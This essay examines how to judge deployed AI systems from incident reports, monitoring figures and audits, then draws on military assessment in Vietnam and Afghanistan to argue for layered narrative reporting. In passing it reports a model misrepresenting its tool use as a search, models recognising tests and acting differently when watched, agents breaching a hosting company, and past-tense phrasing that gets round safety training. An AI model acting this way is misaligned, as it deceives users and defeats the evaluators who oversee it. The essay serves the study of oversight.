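# Judging the safety of deployed AI systems from incident reports, monitoring statistics and audits

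## What it means to judge a deployed AI system from field evidence

Field evidence is information about how an AI system behaves in real use, rather than in the tests its developer runs before release. It comes in three main forms. An incident report records a particular harm that a system caused or nearly caused. A monitoring statistic is a number computed from usage records, such as the share of conversations that an automatic classifier flags. A qualitative audit is a close examination of selected cases, records and people's accounts that ends in a written judgment. Developers, regulators and accident investigators rely on all three to decide what to do about deployed systems, from chatbots with hundreds of millions of users to fleets of driverless taxis. The three can support different conclusions, and there is no agreed method for combining them.

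### Why tests before release leave the question open

Testing before release exposes no member of the public to harm and provides most of the evidence a developer has when deciding whether to release a system, but the results only weakly predict what happens afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts with the backing of over 30 countries, calls this an "evaluation gap" and gives three reasons for it. First, many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) fail to measure the ability their makers had in mind. Second, good scores do not guarantee good behaviour with real users. In one experiment, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Third, testers cannot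 think of everything users might try. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get round a model's safety training.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested how well misbehaviour in OpenAI's models could be predicted before release. They took the openings of real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, counted the misbehaviour in those replies, and later compared the counts with what happened after release. As a baseline, they used one of OpenAI's standard tests, a collection of prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before. When the real frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the standard test, which is roughly chance.

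Better tests are possible, but even some of the simulation's forecasts were far off. In one misbehaviour, the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the rate in use was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to remove. Rare failures are a harder problem. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million, but it would occur about a hundred times in a service that handles a billion.

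Models can also often recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests and 5.4% of real conversations. Test results can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

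The system tested may also differ from the product. Developers frequently test a bare model and then ship it inside software that gives it tools and lets it act. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that testing only the bare model mischaracterises models that will work as agents. Testing is still useful, especially for catastrophic failures, which nobody wants to discover in use. But a good test result is a forecast, and somebody has to check it against how the system behaves in use.

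### An example of each form

In the autumn of 2025, officials in Texas reported that Waymo's driverless taxis kept passing stopped school buses in violation of state law. By December they had counted at least 19 cases since the start of the school year, and Waymo recalled its vehicles, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). These incident reports showed that the behaviour was real and recurrent, which was enough to justify a repair, but they did not show how often a Waymo car that meets a stopped bus will pass it.

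In October 2025, OpenAI published a monitoring statistic showing that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) quotes it alongside an estimate of 850 million weekly users in December 2025, and the two together imply about 1.3 million people a week. No collection of news stories could reveal a number on that scale. But the statistic describes the state of the users and doesn't measure whether ChatGPT's replies helped or hurt them.

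The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, also audited one of the school-bus cases, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the recall. According to the NTSB, a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No" to a prompt, and the car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash. The NTSB's findings suggested that the cause lay at least partly with the people who assist the cars remotely, whereas a simple count of cases would have made this one look like another sign that the recall had failed. The investigation could not show how many of the other cases had the same cause.

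### The exact form of a safety question

An evaluator can judge whether a deployed AI system is behaving safely only after specifying at least six things: which harm, to whom, in which uses, over what period, compared with what, and for which decision.

The choice of which harm to count can reverse the verdict. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported that by January 2026 the Austin school district had counted about two dozen illegal passings of school buses by Waymo cars, none of which involved a collision. That record shows about two dozen harms if an illegal passing counts as one, but none if only an injury to a child does. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. That could well be true, but testing it would require knowing how many stopped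 buses the cars met, how many they passed illegally, and the same two numbers for human drivers on the same roads.

Mengesha and colleagues offer a template for the countable part of such a question: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the risk event and T the timeframe. For the buses, the question might be "Among stopped school buses in Austin that a driverless Waymo car approached, how many did the car pass illegally per school year?" Their method then compares two periods, which shows how the technology performed relative to a year earlier. A regulator who wants a comparison with human drivers has to add it separately.

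Different decisions need different evidence. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit after finding that the cars' freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A handful of cases can reasonably support a restriction like this, since the failure was obvious, the restriction covered one use, and the department can lift it later. The December recall was a decision to fix the system, and it also rested on a short run of similar cases. Withdrawing a product altogether, as US drug regulators do in extreme cases, burdens its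 users much more and seems to call for a comparison with whatever they would use instead. Letting a system continue may require the most evidence, since it needs some assurance that harms are rare, which a short list of known incidents cannot give.

### From harms to reports

Suppose the question is exact. The most visible evidence will usually be a count of reports, and a count depends on three quantities. Exposure is the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred. The harm rate is the number of harms divided by the exposure. The reporting probability is the chance that a harm which occurred ends up in the records that somebody counts. Multiplying them gives the number of reports to expect:

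expected reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

Mengesha and colleagues say that a raw count mixes these three factors together. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point. Both borrow from epidemiology, where a rise in recorded cases may reflect more disease or just more testing.

The number of incident reports can rise even as the harm rate falls. For example, if a chatbot's use doubles in a year, its developer halves the rate of harm per use, and press coverage makes users twice as likely to report a harm, the number of reports will double.

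| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 10 million | 20 million | × 2 |
| Harm rate | 4 per 100,000 | 2 per 100,000 | × ½ |
| Harms that occurred | 400 | 400 | none |
| Reporting probability | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Expected reports | 20 | 40 | × 2 |

Reports double, while the risk per conversation halves and the number of harms stays at 400. Someone deciding whether to use the chatbot should care about the halved rate, and a health ministry planning services for the injured should care about the unchanged total. Neither can get the figure they need from the doubled report count alone. By the same identity, reports can fall while the system gets worse, for example if the developer makes its complaint form harder to find.

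A report count alone cannot determine the harm rate, because exposure and the reporting probability are also unknown and need separate evidence. Dividing the count by exposure does give an approximate lower bound. In the example, 20 reports from 10 million conversations give 0.2 harms per 100,000 conversations. The true rate cannot be much lower if the reports are genuine and free of duplicates, and here it is twenty times higher. The identity describes expected reports, so a small count can rise or fall by chance alone. The reporting probability is an average over harms of every severity. Newspapers are more likely to report deaths than near misses, so a change in the mix of harms will change the average even if reporting habits stay the same.

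A severe incident does not always lead to a report either. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes how OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and how California officials judged the incident to be below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

### How researchers have sorted the evidence

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) made an early attempt to organise this information in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, sorting it by its place in the supply chain. Their first category, model integration and use, covers which businesses and sectors build on a model and how heavily; their example is the US Census Bureau's survey of business use of AI. The second, application use, covers what happens inside a particular product, as its logs or a field test would show. The third, incidents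 and impacts, covers harms, near misses and wider social effects.

The scheme matches the identity fairly well. Integration and usage data supply the exposure, application logs can help with the harm rate, and incident data supply the reports. These data are rarely combined because model hosts tend to hold the integration and usage data, application developers the logs, and outsiders much of the incident data. Stein and colleagues therefore want governments to link them, for instance by requesting usage figures for each sector and comparing incidents with those figures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still uses the scheme's categories, while noting that developers apply the practices inconsistently and rarely standardise them.

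The fullest recent survey is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March as NIST AI 800-4. The researchers began with 23 papers and a draft set of categories. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops, one each for federal staff (33 people), outside experts (26) and a larger consortium (157). They give total attendance as over 250, though these figures add up to 216. They also expanded the literature review to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into six categories of monitoring.

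| Category | What it asks | A problem NIST found |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | No established baselines or thresholds for performance |
| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Little knowledge of who the users are and what they intend |
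| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Incident logs miss harms spread thinly over many people |

Other gaps affect all six. Practitioners lack trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools, they cannot see properties of the model such as the data behind it, and the channels for sharing information, including information about incidents, are immature. One attendee said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor detected an anomaly. Attendees were also still asking how monitoring differs from an audit and how to balance automated checks against human ones. Rao and colleagues collected opinions from people in the field and did not measure how well any monitoring works,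 so their survey is best read as evidence of what practitioners find hard.

### A score or a written judgment

Those last two questions lead to the main choice in judging a deployed system. One option is to turn each source into a number and add the numbers into a weighted score. Scores are easy to update and to compare across systems and years, and they leave a writer less room to slant the result. But a score can hide the distinctions that the identity makes. It is also prone to two problems that attendees raised at the NIST workshops: Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being informative once people are under pressure to improve it, and the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data are easy to get.

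The other option is to have the people closest to each body of evidence write down what they conclude and why, and to pass those judgments on with the evidence attached. Readers can then still see the case of the remote worker in Novi. This approach is slow, and it depends heavily on who does the writing. Abraham and colleagues first tried a statistical model that corrected incident counts for exposure, reporting delay and media attention. They judged it and similar models inadequate for determining risk, and turned instead to panels of experts who use the statistics as one input. Ben Connable, a military analyst, had earlier reached a similar conclusion in his critique of how headquarters added up local numbers in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

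## The case against central scores: Vietnam and Afghanistan

Centralized assessment means judging a whole campaign from standard numbers that local units collect and headquarters adds up. The United States built an elaborate system for this during the Vietnam War, and the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, built several more about forty years later. Both wars were counterinsurgencies, in which a government and its foreign allies compete with armed rebels for control of the population. Connable, a retired US Marine Corps intelligence officer at the research organisation RAND, studied both efforts and argued in *Embracing the fog of war* (2012) that centralized, quantitative assessment fails in wars as unpredictable as these. He also presented the argument about Vietnam in a chapter of *Innovation in Operations Assessment*, a NATO volume edited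 by Williams, Bexfield and colleagues.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The same event can mean different things in different places, so a count of events has no fixed meaning across a country.
2. Headquarters demands numbers that people in the field cannot collect accurately.
3. Those people gain more by reporting progress than by reporting trouble.
4. Adding the numbers up removes the local detail that a commander needs in order to decide anything.
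5. The national total therefore misleads the people who rely on it.

Inaccurate reports would not necessarily ruin a national total, because errors in both directions tend to cancel across thousands of reports. If each of 12,000 independent ratings were typically wrong by one grade, as often too high as too low, their average would typically be wrong by about a hundredth of a grade (one divided by the square root of 12,000). Errors that all lean the same way do not cancel, so the objection about inaccuracy depends on the claim that incentives pushed reports in one direction. If the claims about local meaning and lost detail are right, even an accurate total could be useless for deciding what to do next.

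### Why headquarters wanted numbers

American commanders trusted numbers in Vietnam partly because numbers had been useful to them in the Second World War. The Army Air Forces built up a team of nearly 400 analysts during that war, including Robert McNamara, who studied the efficiency of bombers and was later Secretary of Defense when the war in Vietnam escalated. According to Connable, wartime analysts could make a logical, quantified case for how far the loss of the ball-bearing plant at Schweinfurt or the oil refinery at Ploesti would set back the German war effort.

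When the Korean War became a war of attrition in 1951, captured ground was no longer a usable sign of progress, and army officers turned to the number of enemy soldiers killed. The aim in Vietnam was even vaguer. Douglas Kinnard surveyed over 100 American generals who had served there or been involved in the war, and their main complaint was the lack of clear strategic guidance from Washington. With no agreed goal to measure against, the services counted almost anything they could call militarily relevant, including the bars of soap they gave to villagers.

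*Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014), a short history of military assessment, finds that demand for assessments seems to rise as obvious progress becomes scarcer. If so, leaders ask for the most numbers in the wars where numbers are hardest to interpret.

The body count was the most notorious of these numbers. Commanders had to show that their troops killed many enemy fighters for each American who died, but Vietnam's terrain often made it impossible to count corpses, and soldiers died on missions to count them. Many officers gave up and invented figures. Philip Caputo, who led a Marine platoon, recalled a rule of thumb that any dead Vietnamese counted as Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South.

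Even an honest count of enemy casualties would have meant little to anyone who did not know how many fighters the enemy started with. In the summer of 1974, a study group from the House of Representatives still thought a North Vietnamese military victory unlikely, according to an article in Small Wars Journal. Kapstein recounts in *Military Metrics* that the casualty figures seemed to show Hanoi could not take such losses much longer, yet Saigon fell within nine months of the study's publication.

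### The Hamlet Evaluation System

American officials used body counts to measure the fighting. They also wanted to measure "pacification", roughly the South Vietnamese government's hold on the countryside, so the CIA and the Department of Defense developed the Hamlet Evaluation System. It started in 1967 under CORDS, the office in charge of pacification.

The process began with a worksheet that the American adviser in each district had to complete for every hamlet. Bithorn (2014), in *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan*, describes the first version, which called for ratings on 18 indicators of government or insurgent control. Hamlets received a letter from A to E, or a V:

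| Rating | What it meant |
|---|---|
| A | Enemy forces very unlikely to have entered the inhabited areas that month; the Viet Cong collect no taxes |
| B | Much like A, but night security is weaker and the Viet Cong may collect taxes now and then |
| C | Marginal security at night; the government's hamlet chief is usually there only in daylight |
| D | Enemy forces likely to have entered that month; marginal security day and night |
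| E | The Viet Cong are the main authority day and night, though friendly forces may visit |
| V | The Viet Cong are in full control |

To fill in the worksheet, the adviser was supposed to visit each hamlet every month where possible and consult four sources, two of them Vietnamese. Officials then converted the adviser's opinions into numbers and, in Connable's account, treated the results as objective data. They combined the numbers into a single pacification figure for about 12,000 hamlets, which they used to show progress in steps as small as a hundredth of a per cent. If every hamlet counted equally, a step that small would represent about one hamlet, which the adviser might never have seen.

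Connable calculates that an adviser working every day of the month could cover 30 hamlets, generously assuming that one day was enough to travel to a hamlet, look round, interview four people and complete the form. A district might contain from 50 to 200 hamlets or more.

| Hamlets in the district | Days needed to visit them all | Most an adviser could visit in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 60% |
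| 100 | 100 | 30% |
| 200 | 200 | 15% |

These are upper limits, since the advisers had other work. A 1968 handbook for advisers in Quang Nam province did not mention the evaluation system. The many duties it listed included running a combat operations centre, supporting their Vietnamese counterparts in combat, guarding the district compound and helping root out the Viet Cong's local organisation. An adviser who could spare five days a month for hamlet visits would have seen one in ten hamlets in a small district and one in forty in a large one. Many hamlets were also under enemy control or hard to reach.

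Senior staff in the Office of the Secretary of Defense assumed that advisers could rate only a few of the 18 indicators by direct observation, and that most advisers could not visit all their hamlets in a month. Advisers still sent in the forms, but some wrote down "whatever seemed reasonable", and many reported on hamlets they had never visited and knew almost nothing about.

Advisers' incentives favoured good news. They were reluctant to lower a rating because a downgrade could bring an investigation or a reprisal from above, while rising ratings suggested that they were doing their jobs. They also got back little that helped them locally, so they had no reason of their own to care whether the data were right. The effect can be large even if nobody tells an outrageous lie. An adviser with 100 hamlets who moved one into the "pacified" group every two months, and never moved one out, would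 report a gain of 30 percentage points over five years in a district where nothing had changed.

The national figure rose slowly and steadily from 1967, and by 1972 over 90% of the countryside was rated as pacified. But advisers said that the Viet Cong quietly controlled many top-rated hamlets. These hamlets failed what the advisers called the sleep test, meaning that an outsider who spent the night there might not survive.

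It is hard to establish how much of the rise was false. Connable concedes that he cannot prove widespread fabrication. Padded reports would produce a slow, steady climb, but so would a government that was gradually gaining ground. The advisers' accounts show that some A ratings were wrong, but not what share. Thomas Thayer, who ran the Pentagon's wartime assessment branch, later wrote that independent reporting systems supported the findings from the hamlet data, though he had built much of his own work on that data. The fall of Saigon does not settle the question either, since the ratings measured control of villages and not the strength of North Vietnam's regular army. It does seem clear that a reader of the national figure could not tell a real gain from a padded one. That is a serious defect in a number meant to guide strategy, even if much of the gain was real.

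The national figure also left out what the advisers understood best. They also wrote narrative reports, and in February 1968 the team in Phong Dinh province used one to describe serious threats to the whole mission and recommend local remedies. A commander could act on such a report, but could not learn from a half-point rise in the national figure where the trouble was or what to do about it. In 1969, however, the American command in Saigon limited the province reports to four pages to make them easier to read.

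The command had so many numbers that it could easily pick the favourable ones. Congressman Paul McCloskey, a former Marine, visited its headquarters for briefings and could not recall hearing of any unfavourable trend. He also saw a manual instructing staff to give visiting members of Congress only facts that reflected well on the command. An article on History News Network quotes *Time* magazine's conclusion in early 1970 that "every assessment of the war is self-contradictory", because for each hopeful sign there was a less hopeful one.

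### Afghanistan up to 2011

ISAF created a dedicated assessment group in early 2009. Jonathan Schroden, an analyst who worked on assessments in Afghanistan, describes its first method, known as a "roll-up", in his chapter of the NATO volume. The group collected quantitative metrics, weighted them, and averaged them into scores at successively higher levels. The choice of metrics drew so much criticism that the head of the group admitted, "Our metrics suck." Schroden also judged that the formulas hid causes and effects.

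The method then changed with almost every commander. General Stanley McChrystal, who arrived in mid-2009, gave more weight to the judgment of officers in the field. At around the same time, a subordinate headquarters began asking regional commands to rate each district against a few set conditions on a colour scale, and it mapped the ratings across the country. When General David Petraeus took over in mid-2010, the force went back to mostly quantitative metrics, displayed on a scale from red to green. Other organisations also built their own systems. People at a NATO conference in 2009 listed more than 20 operational assessments.

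Averaging colours or letter grades is questionable even when every grade is right. Grades put villages in order but do not measure how far apart the grades are, so whoever averages them has to invent the gaps. Suppose one district has two villages with grades A and D, and another has two villages with grade C. Scoring A to E as 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives the first district an average of 3.5 and the second 3. Scoring them as 5, 4.5, 4, 2 and 1 keeps the same order but gives 3.5 and 4, which puts the second district ahead although nothing has changed in any village. Headquarters can avoid this by reporting how many villages have each grade, but then it no longer has a single score.

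The volume of reporting also grew out of proportion to its use. Connable writes that one regional command required its units to report over 400 categories of metrics, and that a senior assessment officer in Kabul estimated that units across the theatre had to report over 2,000 in 2011. RAND interviewed an estimated 300 NATO military and civilian officials who produced or received assessments of the campaign, and none described the process as useful or relevant to decisions. Several officials openly admitted, some in large official meetings, that they had falsified data to meet demands they could not otherwise satisfy. Connable thinks fabrication was probably less common than in Vietnam.

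The interviews are strong evidence that the process failed decision-makers, since they were among those who found no use for it. They are weaker evidence about whether the numbers were accurate, because an official can ignore an accurate figure that arrives late or is irrelevant to the decision. RAND finished the interviews in early 2012, so they mostly concern the methods in use before ISAF revised its process.

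White (2017), in *Learning from the Struggle to Assess Counterinsurgency and Stabilization Operations in Afghanistan*, describes similar habits in the field between 2009 and 2011. Overloaded staff made up results to "satisfy the beast", and critics called the coloured maps "coloring book assessments". White also explains how a correct count could mislead. A fall in recorded bombs might mean that an area had become safer, but it might also mean that the insurgents had left for reasons of their own, or that American forces had shifted their patrols to places without insurgents.

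The metric ISAF publicised most in these years, the number of attacks started by the enemy, had the same weakness. Drawing on a 2013 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Bithorn argues that ISAF favoured it because it showed the most flattering trend. During the surge of American troops in 2010, the insurgents stopped making attacks they knew would bring them heavy losses, and the count fell. But they kept fighting for political influence, and could win even if they lost nearly every battle. Meanwhile, official American reports dropped maps showing progress in governance and security by district.

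Two critics in the same issue of the *Naval War College Review* disagreed about how serious the problems were. Downes-Martin (2011), in *Operations Assessment in Afghanistan Is Broken*, called the process untrustworthy and warned that commanders who endorsed its products risked their credibility, but he thought regional commanders had the authority and the means to repair it. Schroden (2011), in *Why Operations Assessments Fail*, judged that trying to measure progress was doing more harm than good "for fundamental reasons". He aimed his subtitle, *It's Not Just the Metrics*, at the many people who hoped that a better list of metrics would solve the problem.

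Later testimony does not suggest that anyone found such a list. *The Pitfalls and Possibilities of the Measurement Revolution for National Security* (Bueno de Mesquita, Collins and colleagues, 2020) reports that the war in Afghanistan generated petabytes of data that rarely informed strategy. It quotes a former National Security Council official who said the council had tried troops trained, levels of violence and control of territory as measures, but none gave an accurate picture.

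### The case for wartime numbers

Numbers have been useful in war, and Connable does not propose a general rule against them. In the Second World War, the Allies had a clear aim, the total defeat of the Axis powers, and analysts could get accurate data on factors that clearly affected it, such as oil supplies. He also credits quantitative analysis with saving thousands of lives in later wars, citing work on logistics in Korea, air sorties in Vietnam, and methods for countering roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. In each of these cases, analysts had a bounded problem and could tell fairly soon whether a change had helped. The numbers failed when headquarters used them to judge whether the side it supported was winning, which was a much broader question.

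The critique therefore holds only under certain conditions, which Connable identifies as ill-defined strategies, complex environments and shifting aims. In Strategic Studies Quarterly, a reviewer of *Embracing the Fog of War* finds this limit unconvincing. The reviewer writes that nothing in the objection to aggregated numbers seems specific to counterinsurgency, so a reader may wonder whether centralized assessment suits any war. The record of the Second World War is fairly good evidence that it suits some. But the conditions can hold to different degrees, and wars other than counterinsurgencies can also have confused strategies.

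The political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher later used the hamlet data to study violence in civil war, and Connable himself quotes their verdict that no other systematic database covers the local dynamics of a civil war over so large an area and period. Their use of the data is consistent with his critique, because researchers can compare hamlets, look for signs of bad reporting and discard what looks unreliable. They can take years to do this, and nobody's career depends on the answer. They also do not need the single national figure, which hides the differences between hamlets that make the data worth studying. The database's value to researchers suggests that advisers recorded more than noise, but it does not show that the national total was fit to guide a war.

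Bithorn, a US Army major who had commanded a company in Afghanistan, went further and wanted a similar system there. He shared much of Connable's disgust with the Afghan metrics, but he objected that they measured the wrong thing. ISAF was counting enemy attacks in a war that was supposed to be about the population. The hamlet system had at least assessed who governed each village, repeatedly over several years, so an analyst could follow a trend. He thought an army should have such a system in place from the start of a counterinsurgency.

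He could also point to improvements made in 1969, when a revision replaced many of the advisers' judgments with factual questions, such as whether a hamlet had a market or a government chief. One question asked whether local residents who were prime targets of the Viet Cong slept in their own homes at night. This resembles the advisers' sleep test, so the designers evidently understood what a daytime visit could miss. Answers to factual questions are harder to fudge than an opinion about "marginal" security, and someone else can check them. But the revision didn't give advisers more time to visit hamlets, and an adviser who had never seen a hamlet would still have to guess whether it had a market.

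Bithorn acknowledges the system's limits, quoting Robert Komer, the first head of CORDS, who admitted that the ratings allowed only indirect inferences about what villagers thought of either side. As part of his supporting evidence, Bithorn cites strong correlations between a hamlet's security and the Viet Cong's ability to tax and recruit there. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the definitions of several grades already mentioned taxation, so some of the correlation with taxes may have been built into the ratings.

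### Whether accurate data would have helped

Much of Connable's evidence concerns bad data, so a critic could reply that better data would have solved the problem. Strategic Studies Quarterly's reviewer thinks Connable should have ruled out that reply with a more radical claim. Two hamlets could be alike in everything anyone can count, with perfect records for both, and roadside bombs could increase in each. In one hamlet, the increase could be the last effort of a retreating enemy, and in the other, a sign that insurgents are settling in among the population. Adding the two increases together would misrepresent both, and more accurate data would not help.

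Suppose bombs rise from 10 to 15 in each of two hamlets, and that this means the enemy is desperate in the first but security has got worse in the second. Headquarters sees a rise from 20 to 30, and whichever of the two conclusions it draws will be wrong about one hamlet. To read the total correctly, it would need to learn what an extra bomb means in each place from somebody who is there. An analyst who knew this could attach the right sign to each count and then add them up. The objection is therefore less to adding the figures than to adding them before anyone has interpreted them locally.

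The reviewer shows that this can happen but gives no evidence of how often it does, and the usefulness of the total depends on that. If an equal rise in bombs is bad news in 90 hamlets out of 100 and good news in the other ten, the total misleads only about those ten. If the split is even, the total is worthless as a guide to security. Nobody seems to have measured the split in Vietnam or Afghanistan. The objection also applies more strongly to ISAF's counts of attacks than to the hamlet ratings, since a rating was already an interpretation, and an adviser who believed that the bombs were a sign that the insurgents were losing could give the hamlet a good grade.

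Goodhart's law would remain a danger even if the data were accurate. The reviewer warns of "winning the metric but losing the campaign", as soldiers might if they oppressed a village to keep casualties down.

White, by contrast, mainly blames the institutions that ran the war. He traced how civilian and military staff used several new assessment frameworks from 2009 and found that none worked as its designers had intended, although many users thought them helpful. The coalition had never agreed on a shared interpretation of the mission, so each user measured progress towards their own. Separate chains of command used different frameworks in the same area, and staff turnover disrupted the few that caught on. On this view, changing the method cannot fix the problems of an organisation that has not decided what it is trying to achieve. Connable partly agrees, since he also begins with the lack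 of a clear strategy, but the two differ over how much a better method could do before there is one.

The Vietnam record gives White's side some support, because the written assessments from the top were also poor. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, sent long narrative reports to Washington. In his report for September 1967, he wrote that the enemy had again been defeated in its efforts to win a major victory, and that the morale and fighting spirit of one South Vietnamese corps "continue to be good". He generally offered no evidence for such statements, though he did give the number of South Vietnamese troops airlifted around one region, which was 33,970. The pressure to show progress had shaped his prose as much as it had shaped the advisers' ratings. Connable nevertheless judges the advisers' narratives more honest and accurate than the figures, because the advisers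 could keep to what they knew and felt able to say what they did not know.

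## Layered narrative reporting as an alternative

Connable proposes replacing central scores with contextual assessment, which builds on the kind of writing that advisers in Vietnam were already doing. People at each level of command write down how the campaign is going in their area and why they think so, then send these judgments upward with the context intact. A company or regulator could use the general form of this idea, layered narrative reporting, in which each level writes its own judgment and attaches the reports from below.

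In the NATO volume edited by Williams and colleagues, Connable argues that decision-makers in irregular wars have to rely on informed but subjective assessments from commanders they trust, along with their own professional judgment and other sources. He warns that they will never get a clear or simple picture. Contextual assessment offers something more modest than the precision of a national score. A general who reads that a province is in trouble should be able to find out where the trouble is, who says so, and on what evidence.

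### How a layered report works

Whoever is closest to events, such as a district adviser, first writes a short judgment of what has changed, what probably caused the change, what remains unknown and what somebody should do about it. The report should include numbers, each placed next to the claim it supports with a note of its source. Staff at the next level up read several of these reports, write a judgment about their own larger area, and send it on with the originals. They may disagree with a report from below, but they must do so in their own text and leave the original unchanged.

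Take again the two hamlets where roadside bombs rise from 10 to 15, call them A and B, and put them in the same district. A layered report might treat them like this:

| Level | What its writer adds | What it sends up |
|---|---|---|
| District | In A, traders are back on the road and two bomb-makers have surrendered, so the insurgents are probably leaving. In B, families are moving out, so the insurgents are probably settling in. Nobody knows who supplies the explosives. | Its own report |
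| Province | Agrees about B and asks for a police post there. Doubts the reading of A, because a neighbouring district saw similar signs just before an attack. | Its own report and the district's |
| Region | Three other provinces report the same explosives. Recommends tracing the supplier before moving any police. | Its own report and all those below it |
| National headquarters | Decides on the police post and the search for the supplier. | Orders, and an answer to the district |

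The layered report keeps the count, two opposite interpretations of it, and a disagreement about one of those interpretations. A commander who wants to settle the disagreement knows which hamlet to ask about. The reply sent to the district also gives its adviser a reason to make the next report accurate.

Attaching the original reports lets a suspicious reader find warnings that the summaries left out. If each of three levels passes on a given warning 80% of the time, only about half of all warnings reach the top through the summaries (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), even though nobody has suppressed very much.

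*The Subprime Strategy Crisis* (Livieratos, 2021) describes what happens without that protection. Livieratos, a US Army strategist who served in Afghanistan, compares assessments of that war to mortgage-backed securities, which banks repackaged so many times that few people knew which loans were inside. Military reports likewise combined useful, irrelevant and subjective measurements. Members of Congress saw a general's overall verdict and had little means of examining the measurements behind it.

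### What the Vietnam narratives kept and lost

One surviving document from Vietnam looks much like a layered report. The advisory team in Phong Dinh province supplemented its February 1968 warning with narratives from the district advisers, so headquarters received two levels of judgment together. The document covered threats ranging from the local fighting to overall strategy. Unlike an adviser who had to fill in a rating, the people who wrote it could keep to what they knew.

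A single candid report is weak evidence, and candor was easy in February 1968. The Tet Offensive, a wave of communist attacks on towns and cities across South Vietnam, had begun at the end of January, and it would have been hard to write that all was well. A tougher test would be a report from a quiet month in which only the adviser knew that something was wrong. Connable says only that the Phong Dinh report was "probably" far more accurate than the body counts, and his chapter does not check a sample of narratives against later events.

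It was also hard to get good narratives to people who could use them. Connable finds that staff rarely, or at least not clearly, worked them into an overall assessment, partly because analysts in Saigon and Washington could not chart a long narrative. The American command made this worse in 1969 by capping province reports at four pages. A team with six districts would have had two-thirds of a page for each, even if it added nothing of its own. Explanations and doubts are the natural things to cut, because they take more words than conclusions.

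The command could have avoided this loss and still had short reports by capping the summary at four pages for busy readers and attaching the longer version for anyone who was worried.

General Westmoreland's monthly reports to Washington show that length and prose are not enough either. In his September 1967 report, he mentioned that one airmobile operation had killed 70 Viet Cong, that the Viet Cong in one corps area had lost 75 more weapons than in August, and that a provincial road had improved from amber to green. Connable describes such reports as little more than lists of figures with brief, unqualified opinions at either end. He points out that when Westmoreland called the fighting spirit of South Vietnamese troops "good", he could have meant that they fought like Spartans or merely that they had not collapsed.

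Westmoreland was, in effect, assessing his own campaign. Attaching the advisers' reports might have helped, but only if a sceptical official in Washington had chosen to compare his "good" with what the advisers in that corps area were writing.

### The Afghan headquarters in 2012

ISAF moved some way towards layered reporting after General John Allen took command in 2011. Allen told its assessment group to be "revolutionary". He wanted an assessment that would make senior leaders argue with one another and lead to actions he could take, order or request. Schroden worked with the group from November 2011 to February 2012 and helped design the new process, which he describes in a chapter of the volume edited by Williams and colleagues.

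One half of the process covered the campaign plan, which listed eight essential tasks. The commands below ISAF headquarters judged progress on each task in up to four areas: security, governance, the economy and society, and relations with neighbouring countries. They used five levels, each with a written definition. In an invented example about securing "area A", the lowest level for governance meant key officials were absent, and the highest meant all of them were present and actively improving security.

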